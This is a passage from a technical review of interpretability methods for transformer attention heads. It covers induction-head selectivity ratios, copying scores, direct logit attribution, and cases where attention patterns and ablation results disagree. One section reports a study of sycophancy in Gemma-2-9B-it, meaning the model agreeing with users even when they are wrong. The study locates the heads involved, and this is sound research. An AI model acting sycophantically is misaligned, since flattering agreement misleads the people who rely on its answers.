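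The formula also limits the ratio to 255, the score of a head that gives all its attention to the target. Yet Xu reports an induction ratio of 681 in a 124-million-parameter model, previous-token ratios of 23,634 to 81,792 in three models, and one of about 98 million in Pythia 1B. These ratios cannot come from the formula's constant baseline, so Xu must have measured a baseline for each head, probably as the average attention the head gave to other positions.

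Two other details support this. Xu needed higher numerical precision for early versions of Pythia 1B because some baseline values were too small for the 16-bit format used elsewhere. A constant baseline of 1/255 would not be too small for that format. In a separate experiment, a head that gave 0.268 of its attention to the target had a reported ratio of 95. With 256 tokens, the printed formula gives 68, while dividing by the average attention to the other positions gives 93, which is closer to the reported value.

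The choice of baseline makes little difference for weak heads and a huge difference for strong ones:

| Attention on the target | Ratio with the constant 1/255 | Ratio with the average of the other 255 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26 | 28 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 64 |
| 0.50 | 128 | 255 |
| 0.90 | 230 | 2,295 |
| 0.99 | 252 | 25,245 |

With a measured baseline, very large ratios mostly reflect how little attention the head leaves for other positions. Xu contrasts the highest induction ratio in the 124-million-parameter model, 681, with the highest in Pythia 410M, 203. If the baseline is the average in the last column, the two heads put about 0.73 and 0.44 of their attention on the induction position, so a ratio more than three times as large corresponds to about 1.6 times as much attention.

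The induction ratio also depends on whether the baseline includes the attention sink. For example, a head might give 0.90 of its attention to the first position, 0.05 to the induction target and the remaining 0.05 evenly to everything else. Its ratio is 13 if the average includes the first position and 254 if it does not, so the choice of baseline determines whether the head passes the threshold of 50. Reports of selectivity should therefore state which positions the baseline includes and give the raw attention as well.

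### Setting a cutoff

Attention scores form a continuum, so a list of "the induction heads" depends on a cutoff. Xu tried three ways to choose one.

**A fixed threshold** is the simplest option. The value of 50 came from Pythia 410M, where ablating the 11 heads at or above it reduced accuracy on the induction test to zero. Xu applied the same value to other models. This makes the lists easy to reproduce, but there is no reason for one number to suit every model.

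**A null distribution** shows what ratios occur by chance. For each model, Xu drew 500 random positions and computed the ratio as if each were the induction target. The 99th percentile for Pythia 1B was just under 2, which corresponds to less than 1 per cent of the head's attention. In a companion paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu repeated the calculation at five points in that model's training. The 99th percentile stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, but the maximum varied from 7 to 768. At three of the five points, the maximum was higher than the best real induction head's ratio. Xu attributes these extremes to random draws that hit the one position where a head concentrates its attention, so the maximum is useless as a cutoff.

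This null is easy to beat. Even a head that spreads some of its attention over the whole neighbourhood of the earlier match would pass. Comparing against the positions that rival rules predict, such as the match itself and the token before it, is a stricter test.

**A sweep against ablation** looks for the point at which ablating more heads no longer makes the model worse. Xu ablated all heads above 100, then all those above 50, 30, 10 and 2, and measured how often the model still predicted B. The results for three models with about a billion active parameters show how far the methods can disagree:

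| Model | Total heads | Heads above the null's 99th percentile | Heads at 50 or more | Cutoff suggested by the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 | 3 | 10 to 30 (11 to 6 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | 3 | 100 (2 heads) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 70 | 4 | 30 to 50 (4 heads) |

The sweep bases the cutoff on the model's behaviour, but here it relies on few correct answers. Before any ablation, OLMo 1B predicted B in 20 of the 2,000 sequences (1 per cent). After the top two heads were ablated, it did so in only one. The sweep also uses ablation to choose the heads, so independent evidence that they matter would have to come from ablating them on new sequences.

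For most purposes, the null is a good filter for choosing which heads to examine, and Xu recommends a ratio of 2 for this. A fixed threshold is adequate for a shortlist, but if a conclusion depends on exactly which heads are on the list, the experimenter should show that the conclusion holds over a range of cutoffs.

### Why one label per head hides induction heads

Researchers often summarise a model by labelling each head with its strongest pattern. This works badly in models with many attention sinks. Xu found that attention to the first token was the strongest pattern in 54 per cent of heads in Pythia 1B and 78 per cent in OLMo 1B.

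Many of these heads may do nothing else on the test, but some also do induction. Head 14 in layer 11 of Pythia 410M has a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so its label is "first-token", even though ablating it alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test. If the baseline is the average over the other positions, these ratios mean that the head gives about 0.53 of its attention to the first token and 0.33 to the induction target. An induction head would show this pattern if it rested on the first token and kept giving it some attention when there was a match.

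The problem affects more than one unusual head. Xu classified the 30 heads in Pythia 410M that ranked highest on a separate measure, based on how varied their outputs were. Three had induction ratios of at least 50, but only one got the induction label. The solution is to score every head for the claimed pattern and keep all those above the cutoff, whatever else they attend to. Under the printed formula, a head reaches a ratio of 50 with only a fifth of its attention on a pattern, so it can pass the cutoff for several patterns at once.

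Scoring every head can also pick out sink heads that have nothing to do with the task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu looked for heads that match a person's name to the city where that person lives, and found sink heads among the top candidates. A baseline that leaves out the first position would make this more likely, because it can turn a small amount of attention into a large ratio.

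A head's label can also change with the query position. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu repeated the classification at five positions between 50 and 255. Eleven of the 14 current-token heads and seven of the 9 previous-token heads kept their label at all five. A score averaged over many query positions, such as the prefix-matching score, depends less on any one position.

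## Testing what the head writes

The second of the four claims is that the head's output raises the logit of "sat". Testing it requires examining the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, because a high prefix-matching score shows only that the head attends to "sat" at the second "cat".

### Reading the output as logits

The usual method is direct logit attribution. The final residual stream is the sum of all components' outputs, so multiplying one head's output hᵢ by the unembedding matrix W_U gives how much that head adds to each logit. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "sat" and nothing to that of "ran", it multiplies the ratio of the probability of "sat" to that of "ran" by e², about 7.4.

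Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so experimenters usually subtract the mean over the vocabulary first. They can also split the result by attended position, because position j contributes Aᵢⱼ W_U W_O vⱼ. Olsson and colleagues used this split to trace a raised logit to the positions it came from.

Most models normalise the residual stream just before the unembedding, so the effect of one head depends on the size of everything else at that position. A common solution is to hold the normalising factor fixed at its value in the actual run. *Interpretability in the Wild* left the factor out of its main comparison because more careful approximations were complicated and gave similar results.

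### The copying score

Olsson and colleagues turned direct logit attribution into a score for copying:

1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, without repeating them.
2. At each position, multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix.
3. Subtract the mean logit.
4. Set all negative values to zero, which keeps only the increases.
5. Divide the increase for the attended token by the increase for all tokens in the sequence.
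6. Rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, and average over ten sequences.

For example, suppose the sequence is k q m t z, and at z the head attends to t:

| Token | k | q | m | t | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit from the head | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| After subtracting the mean, 1.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Increases only | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The attended token's share is 3.0 / 4.5, or 0.67. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a copying score of 0.33.

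The published description is ambiguous about the denominator. It gives the range of the ratio before rescaling as 0 to 0.5, but a share can go up to 1. If the denominator left out the attended token, the ratio would be 3.0 / 1.5 = 2 here and would have no upper limit. Counting the attended token twice would give a maximum of 0.5. The ratio here would then be 3.0 / 7.5 = 0.4, and the rescaled score would be 0.60. The 0.5 could also be a mistake.

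*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* specifies its version of the copying score in pseudo-code. The denominator is the total increase over all tokens the head could attend to, including the attended one, and the score is not rescaled. The code also applies a softmax before subtracting the mean, which exaggerates the lead of the largest logit. In the example, t is then the only token above the mean, so the score is 1. The same output can therefore score 0.33, 0.60 or 1 depending on the formula, so a paper that reports copying scores should give the formula it used.

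The scale is also easy to misread because a head that doesn't copy would score well below zero. If a head's output had nothing to do with the attended token, that token would get about 1/25 of the increases on average. The head would then score −0.92 with a plain share, or about −0.85 if the attended token counts twice. The head mentioned earlier that scored 0.85 for attention and only 0.20 for copying still gives the attended token about 60 per cent of its increases under the first formula, or 43 per cent under the second. It therefore does copy, though more weakly than the head that scored 0.89.

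Because step 4 discards decreases, the score also cannot distinguish a head that ignores the attended token from one that lowers that token's logit, and both score close to −1. The score is a ratio, so it does not measure how much the head writes, and a head that writes almost nothing can score 1.

### Scoring attention and output together

The prefix-matching score uses repeated sequences, while the copying score uses unrepeated ones. On an unrepeated sequence, an induction head finds no match, so it mostly attends to its default position, usually the first. The copying score therefore mostly measures what the head writes when there is no match. A head could pass both tests even if it never raised the logit of [B] while attending to [B].

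It is better to measure a head's attention to [B] and its effect on the logit of [B] on the same repeated sequences. Tom Lieberum did this in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, checking that the attended [B] itself raised the logit of [B]. On a passage from *Harry Potter* with its first paragraph repeated, he found likely induction heads in two public models, including head 20 in layer 21 of GPT2-XL.

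*Interpretability in the Wild* ran a similar test on its repeated random tokens. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the highest induction attention and among the 20 of 144 that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token. But most of the heads that the study had identified as copying names in ordinary sentences also raised that logit. So raising [B] is not unusual, and the test did not check which other tokens each head raised.

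That check is a test of target specificity at the level of tokens: the head should raise [B] more than it raises the distractors. Suppose three heads all attend strongly to t at the second m in BOS k q m t z k q m, and contribute these amounts to the logits:

| Head | t | k | q | m | z | t minus the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the attended token | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
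| Raises everything in the context | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Lowers the attended token | −2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

The first two heads raise t by the same amount, but only the first raises it more than the other tokens in the context. The second could occur in a deep model if earlier heads had gathered a mixture of nearby tokens at t's position. That head would make the model more likely to repeat some token from the context without affecting which one.

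The distractors should include the current token (m), the successors of other tokens, and, in the two-successor sequences described earlier, the successor that the head does not attend to. They should also include words similar in meaning to [B], to test how narrow the copying is. Adam Scherlis reported that the output circuits of induction heads in two-layer models also raise the logits of semantically similar tokens to some extent. Such a head still does something close to induction, but the claim that it "raises the logit of [B] in particular" is too strong. Testing whether the head matters for other tasks requires separate control tasks.

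A head's output should also vary with its attention from trial to trial. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested this for name mover heads. In a sentence like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", these heads attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit. Over 500 examples, how much a head attended to a name and how much it wrote in that name's direction had a correlation above 0.81. For induction, the experimenter can replace [B] in both copies with another random token and check that the increase moves to the new token.

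### Checking the weights for copying

In models without MLP layers, one can also test for copying without running the model on any text. A head's OV circuit defines a matrix from tokens to logits, M = W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Each entry gives the effect that attending to one token has on the logit of another. The diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit, so they should be mostly positive for a copying head.

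With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises the logits of that same combination. The sum of the eigenvalues also equals the sum of the diagonal. The summary that Olsson and colleagues used is

Σλ / Σ|λ|,

which is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1, for example, give 3/5 = 0.6. People often describe this as the share of positive eigenvalues, but large eigenvalues count for more. It is cheap to compute, because the nonzero eigenvalues of M are the same as those of the much smaller matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small.

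In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that this eigenvalue measure correlated well with their copying score. The eigenvalue measure comes from the weights and the copying score from the head's behaviour on random tokens, so their agreement is good evidence that both measure copying in those models. They also found that every induction head they had examined in the small models had a positive-eigenvalue OV circuit, but many other heads copy too, so this alone does not identify an induction head.

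Even a perfect result describes copying only on average. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on logit of token 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Effect on logit of token 2 | −3 | −1 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets the highest possible score. Yet when the head attends to token 2, it lowers the logit of token 2 and raises that of token 1. Checking the diagonal entries for the tokens in question would reveal this.

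The calculation also assumes that the head reads bare token embeddings. In models with MLP layers, the vector at each position has usually changed a great deal before a head reads it, so the eigenvalues of M may describe the head's effect on inputs it never receives.

### Heads that match prefixes but do not copy

Testing a head's output can overturn a conclusion based on its attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores in their models with more than 16 layers (2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters). Anyone identifying induction heads by attention alone would include these heads, even though they don't meet Olsson and colleagues' definition.

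Olsson and colleagues called them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and left their function open. They may suppress the token they attend to, as the name suggests, but a negative copying score could also mean they write something unrelated. Only their signed contribution to the logit of [B] can distinguish these two cases.

Some heads do write against the copied token. *Interpretability in the Wild* found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to names and lower their logits. On repeated random tokens, these negative name mover heads also pushed down the correct next token. An experimenter who saw only the attention of such a head could get the sign of its effect wrong. (Head 10.7 has since become the standard example of copy suppression.)

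### Testing name movers

The study's test of name movers is a useful template for testing other claims about a head's output because it compares the heads with the rest of the model. For each name in a sample, the researchers took the residual stream at that name after the first MLP layer. They multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest.

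All three name movers scored above 95 per cent, while the average head scored below 20 per cent. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, random output would put the name in the top five about once in 10,000 samples. Even the average head copies far more often than that, so it is a much better baseline than chance. The researchers tested the negative name movers in the same way after reversing the sign of the OV matrix, which solves the sign problem in the copying score. These heads scored 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the average head.

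The test does not show that the heads specialise in names, since a head that copied every kind of token would also pass. Showing that would require repeating the test with words that are not names. The test also assumes perfect attention. The evidence that these heads attend to the right name comes from the sentences themselves, where their attention to it averaged 0.59.

### When the right output is not a copy

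A copying test is the wrong test for a head that is supposed to write something other than what it attends to. For example, a perfect successor head would fail a copying test because it attends to an item in an ordered series and raises the logit of the next one, such as "Tuesday" for "Monday" or "2" for "1" (Gould, Ong and colleagues, *Successor Heads*, 2023).

Gould and colleagues compiled eight series, including the numbers from 1 to 200, days, months and letters. They passed each item's embedding through the first MLP layer, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The head succeeded on "Monday" if "Tuesday" got a higher logit than any other day, including "Monday". The successor score is the proportion of all items on which the head succeeds, and a head that scores above half is a successor head. Random output would succeed on one day in seven and one number in 200, so the threshold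 is well above chance. They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The other days are good distractors because they are the most likely wrong answers. But since the score compares "Tuesday" only with other days, it doesn't show whether the head raises "Tuesday" above unrelated words. It also doesn't reveal a pattern in the errors. The highest-scoring head in the model Pythia-1.4B gives higher logits to later items in a series than to earlier ones, so "raises the next item" doesn't fully describe its output.

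Gould and colleagues also tested their account by editing the head's input. They had found directions in the model's activations that correspond to the last digit of a number. For example, "2", "32", "second" and "February" share the direction for 2. When they subtracted the direction for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the direction for 7, the head favoured "eighth" over the other items, as expected if it treated the edited vector like "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but only 53 per cent for months. They did not work for days or letters. The account is therefore well supported for numbers but incomplete for other series.

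A head that scores well on a chosen set of tokens may also produce other outputs. Gould and colleagues measured how much the Pythia head reduced prediction error in a sample of ordinary text, and cases of succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the reduction. The head also helped to predict acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", which tests on the eight series could not have revealed.

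### When later layers use or erase the output

Direct logit attribution skips every later layer, so it misses any effect a head has through later heads. For example, a previous-token head's output at "sat" might favour "cat" as the next word when read as logits, or favour nothing in particular. The function of that output is to change where the induction head attends.

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes a group of heads, which it calls S-inhibition heads, that change the name movers' queries to steer their attention away from one of the names. On sentences like the earlier example, where the correct next word is "Mary" and the other name is "John", GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name is on average 3.55 higher than its logit for the other name. The researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped positions in the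 first clause. The average difference fell to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. Nearly all of this effect comes from changes in what other heads attend to, and a direct reading of the S-inhibition heads' output would not explain it.

Conversely, a head can seem to affect the logits when later components have removed most of its output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write roughly the negative of what head 2 in layer 0 wrote, and together they remove about 90.7 per cent of it. The later heads do this by reading the early head's output, since 91 per cent of it remained after layer 2 when the researchers kept it out of these heads' values, compared with 12 per cent in a normal run.

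Direct logit attribution counts the early head's full output as that head's contribution and the cancellation as the later heads' contribution. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it indicates that the early head favours the sensible completion, "bottom", over "top". This apparent preference didn't depend on the prompt. In 300 random samples, Janiak and colleagues got the same reading when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text. For four other heads with large contributions, the same replacement greatly changed the reading, as it should if a head uses the prompt.

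This replacement is an easy check to add to any direct reading. Janiak and colleagues also recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that a fixed preference for one token averages out. For an induction head, drawing new random tokens for each sequence varies the correct answer automatically.

To include a head's effects through later layers, one has to intervene on the head and run the rest of the model. Feucht and colleagues did this with activation patching, inserting a value recorded on one input into a run on another. They recorded each head's output at the end of a repeated random sequence, inserted it into a run where different tokens replaced the first copy, and measured how much the probability of the correct next token rose. In Llama-2-7b, this increase had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the induction target, so attention only partly predicts which heads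 promote the right token.

The researchers also tested for heads that copy whole words. For example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", so they inserted a head's output just before "w" and measured the probability of "ax" one position later. Direct logit attribution at the patched position measures only the effect on the prediction of "w", so it misses this later effect. Some heads also raised the probability of the second token of a random sequence, but the largest such effect was at least three times smaller than for real names. This suggests that the heads carry meaningful units and not just the next few tokens.

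## When attention patterns mislead

A head can attend to exactly the position the claimed algorithm predicts and still have little or no influence on the model's answer. This can happen for several reasons, and an attention map alone does not show which one applies.

### How a clear pattern can have no effect

The simplest way an attention pattern can mislead is that the head writes very little from the position it attends to. Position j contributes Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to the head's output, so its influence depends on the length of the vector W_O W_V xⱼ as well as on the attention weight Aᵢⱼ. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the whole product. Suppose that at the second "cat", a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the start token, whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.15 to "sat", whose vector has length 4. The two contributions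 have lengths 0.08 and 0.60, so "sat" contributes much more to the output even though the start token gets most of the attention. Similarly, a head with an excellent prefix-matching score could write almost nothing from its target if the target's vector is short.

This correction takes little compute and is worth making, but it measures only how much the head writes. A long vector can point in a direction that no later component uses, and long vectors from different positions can cancel.

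Second, the attended position may hold information from elsewhere. By the middle layers, the residual stream at "sat" contains much more than the identity of that token. In the induction circuit, it contains the previous-token head's mark, which represents "cat". A head that attended to "sat" but read this mark could raise the logit of "cat", and its attention pattern would be identical to that of an induction head.

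Attention sinks can also mislead. Heads often attend to the first token when they find no match, so heavy attention to it is poor evidence that the head uses that token. It also doesn't show that the head writes nothing.

Finally, a head may attend to the right answer because earlier layers have already computed it. If those layers have written "sat" into the residual stream at the second "cat", the head's query can contain "sat" and match the key at the earlier "sat" token. Converting the residual stream to logits just before the head's layer can show whether "sat" is already the top prediction.

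### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer. For each input, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, while changing the output by no more than a small tolerance. Very different weights often gave nearly the same output, so Jain and Wallace argued that the learned weights could not be the only explanation of a prediction.

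*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected that this search chose attention weights freely for each example, whereas a trained network uses one set of parameters to compute the weights for every input. The chosen weights might therefore not correspond to any model that training could produce.

The objection is good, but it doesn't establish that attention maps are explanations. If several positions carry similar vectors, moving attention among them barely changes the output, whichever weights the model learned. This is likely in a recurrent network, where each position's vector already contains information from its neighbours. The fact that other weights would give nearly the same output also doesn't show that the model ignores the weights it has. Kadem and Zheng review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) and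 conclude that attention maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the heads.

### One pattern in three models

Recent studies have directly compared attention patterns with the effects of ablation. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu looked for the same patterns in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks.

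One task used 500 sentences like the earlier example, in which the model has to supply "Mary" and not "John". Xu ranked each model's heads by the ratio of attention on the correct name to attention on the other name, and took the top five as candidate name movers. Xu then replaced these heads' outputs with their averages over the batch, and did the same for ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

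The attention pattern was sharper in Pythia, where the best head's ratio was about 20, than in OLMoE, where it was under 8, but ablating the candidate heads lowered accuracy only in OLMoE. There, ablating the five candidates lowered it by 18 points, compared with 0.5 for random sets of heads. In Pythia, ablating the candidates raised accuracy by 7 points from 90.4 per cent, while ablating random sets raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The gain from ablating the candidates was about one standard deviation above that average, so it is safe to conclude only that removing them did no harm.

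The other patterns were just as inconsistent. In the greater-than task, the models complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two more digits, and the relevant heads attend to "32". In the successor task, they continue an ordered series, and the relevant heads attend to the latest item. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the mean and standard deviation for random sets.

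| Attention pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the correct name (name mover) | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| To the repeated name (S-inhibition) | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| To the starting year (greater-than) | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| To the latest item (successor) | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

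Accuracy fell by more than one point, and by at least two standard deviations more than it did for random sets, in only five of the twelve cases. No pattern met that standard in all three models. The successor results are especially hard to interpret because most of the selected heads are in early layers, where removing almost any five heads can do great damage.

These results do not show that real name movers have no effect in Pythia. Xu's ratio can be high even if a head attends little to either name, and the selection did not test whether the heads copy names. The name movers in GPT-2 small did pass a copying test. The selection of successor heads has a similar weakness. Its top head in Pythia gives only 0.07 of its attention to the latest item and 0.91 to the token before it.

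Xu explains the Pythia result by proposing that the answer is already in the residual stream by the time the candidate name movers run, so their attention reflects it. Ablating the previous-token heads, which are in earlier layers, lowered accuracy by 82 points. This fits Xu's explanation, but so large a drop could also mean that the ablation disrupted the model's processing of the whole sentence.

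A further experiment suggests that the candidates have some effect, and that heads that seem unnecessary on their own can matter when others are missing. Ablating the S-inhibition candidates alone left accuracy at about 57 per cent, while ablating them together with the name-mover candidates left it at 37.6 per cent. The joint ablation also changed the average difference between the logits of the correct and the other name from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average.

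Whether a pattern seems to matter also depends on the metric. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition candidates left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Before any ablation, the model ranked the correct name above the other name in 99.6 per cent of the sentences, but gave it the highest logit overall in only 58.6 per cent. Most of its errors were words that were not names. The 18-point drop after ablating the name movers may therefore mean that these heads help names beat other words, rather than choose between the two names.

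### Sink heads that match the pattern

Another of Xu's tasks shows how much trouble attention sinks can cause. The models completed texts like "Anna lives in Rome. Sam lives in Paris. Anna lives in", and Xu selected heads that attend from the end of the text to the correct city. In Pythia, ablating the top five raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent, while ablating random heads lowered it by 7.6 points. Ablating any one of the five raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

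Four of these five heads attended mainly to the first token. Their attention to the correct city was only 1.2 to 1.4 times their attention to the wrong one. Xu suggests that their output as attention sinks interferes with computing the answer. When Xu excluded heads whose strongest pattern was attention to the first token, the new top five did contribute to the task, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

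Excluding sink heads doesn't always work, and in OLMo it removed the heads that mattered. All five original candidates attended mainly to the first token. Ablating three of them individually lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points, ablating a fourth raised it by 13 points, and ablating the fifth made almost no difference. Ablating together the five heads that remained after the exclusion had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends ablating each candidate separately, which is more work but doesn't assume that a sink head has only one role.

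### A large shift in attention with little effect

The same gap between attention and influence appears in a study of sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 short descriptions of social pressure, each with instructions to play either a neutral person or one of three types of agreeable person. They then compared the attention of 96 heads under the different instructions and ablated the heads.

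Head 12 in layer 26 redistributed its attention more than any other head under all three agreeable personas. Someone using attention to find "the sycophancy head" would pick it first. But Jain and colleagues report that removing it barely changed the model's output. They conclude that the shift in attention is a consequence of information already in the residual stream. In support of this, simple classifiers could identify the persona perfectly from layer 14 onwards, twelve layers before this head. Jain and colleagues give no separate figure for the effect of removing the head, so it is unclear how small the change was.

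They also report the opposite case, head 7 in layer 30, which stood out under ablation although none of their six attention measures picked it out. Zeroing its output changed the model's predictions 13 to 23 times as much as replacing that output with an average. If using the average changes little, the average is a good replacement, so this ratio suggests that the head may mainly supply a constant that later layers expect. They interpret the ratio as almost the reverse, a sign that the head carries information specific to sycophancy, which an average cannot replace. Better evidence of specificity is that ablating the head disrupted one of the three personas 2.34 times as much as the other two.

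Outside language models, too, concentrated attention doesn't reliably show that a head matters. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, and measured the entropy of each head's attention, which is low when a head focuses on a few positions. Two heads in the first layer had nearly the same low entropy, about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a task where the model had to learn y = a × b + c, ablating one of them had the largest effect of any head in the model, while ablating the other had almost none. However, entropy doesn't measure where a head attends, so the two heads may have focused on different positions.

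### Patterns and effects during training

Checkpoints saved during training can show whether a head's attention pattern and its influence develop together. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) took heads classified at the end of training, such as first-position or previous-token heads, and examined them at earlier checkpoints. Xu measured how selectively these heads attended to the expected position, then zeroed their outputs and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of heads.

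| Model and tokens seen in training | Final class of the heads | Selectivity for that class | Effect on accuracy, in standard deviations from random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 1 billion | previous-token | 74 | +1.4 |
| Pythia 1B, 2 billion | first-position | 3.1 | −1.9 |
| OLMo 1B, 2 billion | first-position | 0.6 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, 20 billion | first-position | 4.6 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, 419 billion | first-position | 29.6 | −6.1 |
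| OLMoE 1B-7B, 838 billion | first-position | 187 | −5.8 |

The heads that became first-position heads were important long before their selectivity reached 30, the threshold Xu sets for the class. In OLMoE, their selectivity later rose more than sixfold between two checkpoints without any clear change in their importance. The previous-token heads in Pythia developed their attention pattern before they became important. The pattern was already sharp after a billion tokens, but ablating the heads did not reduce accuracy, and it lowered prediction error by more than ablating random heads did.

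Xu describes the first result as function without form, which suggests that the heads were already doing the job they would do at the end of training. The experiment cannot show this. Xu chose the heads by their final class, so the ablation shows only that they were already useful for something. Xu also measured the effects against only five random sets, so the exact number of standard deviations is uncertain.

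Xu leaves the cause of the second result open, but the induction algorithm suggests one. A previous-token head's marks are useful only if a later head uses them. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, the head that became Pythia's most selective induction head had an induction selectivity of 3.9 after about 1 billion tokens and 172 after 6 billion. The previous-token heads may therefore have been leaving marks that almost nothing used yet. Testing this would require ablating the previous-token heads again at checkpoints where the induction heads were forming.

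### Heads that stop doing induction

Heads can also lose the induction pattern. Xu scored every head in the three models at a series of checkpoints and compared the first set of induction heads with the final set. In each model, the two sets shared only about a third of their combined members. Some heads gained the pattern late, and in Pythia and OLMoE some of the strongest early induction heads lost it.

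Whether a head that had dropped out still mattered depended on what it did next. Xu zeroed such heads at the end of training and measured accuracy on the induction test:

| Heads | Induction selectivity, early to final | Final pattern | Change in accuracy (points) | Standard deviations from random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in Pythia 1B | high to low | attention sink | +0.3 | +1.0 |
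| OLMoE layer 10, head 2 | 59 to 20 | attention sink | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE layer 6, head 1 | 156 to 1 | duplicate-token | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE layer 3, head 15 | never above 1 | duplicate-token | −3.2 | −5.6 |

Ablating the three Pythia heads when the induction pattern first appeared lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. By the end of training, the heads had become attention sinks, and ablating them made no difference.

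In OLMoE, by contrast, head 1 in layer 6 stopped attending to the token after the earlier match and attended to the match itself instead, but induction still depended on the head. The drop of 3.1 points is large relative to the models' baseline, since they predicted the right token in only about 4 to 5 per cent of the test sequences to begin with.

The clearest case is head 15 in layer 3, in the last row of the table. It was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never attended to the induction target more than to an average position. Yet removing it did about as much harm as removing the former induction head. A search for the induction pattern can therefore miss heads that induction depends on, as well as include heads that do nothing for it.

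It is less clear what the duplicate-token heads contribute. Xu describes finding the earlier occurrence of the current token as one step of induction, but the standard two-head algorithm has no separate step for this. The position-copying version does, but it relies on position information that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream and OLMoE does not. Finding out how OLMoE uses these heads would require tracing which later heads read their output. The evidence for this change of role also comes from one training run of one model, so the change may not be common.

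### What attention patterns are good for

Using attention patterns is still the least compute-intensive way to find candidate heads. You can score every head with a single run of the model on a batch of test sequences, while ablating heads individually takes a separate run for each one.

Even a crude use of attention can produce good candidates. In the study with the checkpoints, Xu also grouped heads whose attention was concentrated for the same inputs, regardless of where they attended. In four tests on Pythia and OLMo, ablating the chosen group did more damage than ablating random heads. For example, removing ten heads from OLMo reduced its accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent. But in OLMoE, removing a group of 22 heads improved the model's predictions, both on the inputs Xu had used to find the group and on others. A list of candidates should also include heads that don't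 show the claimed pattern, such as previous-token and duplicate-token heads for induction.

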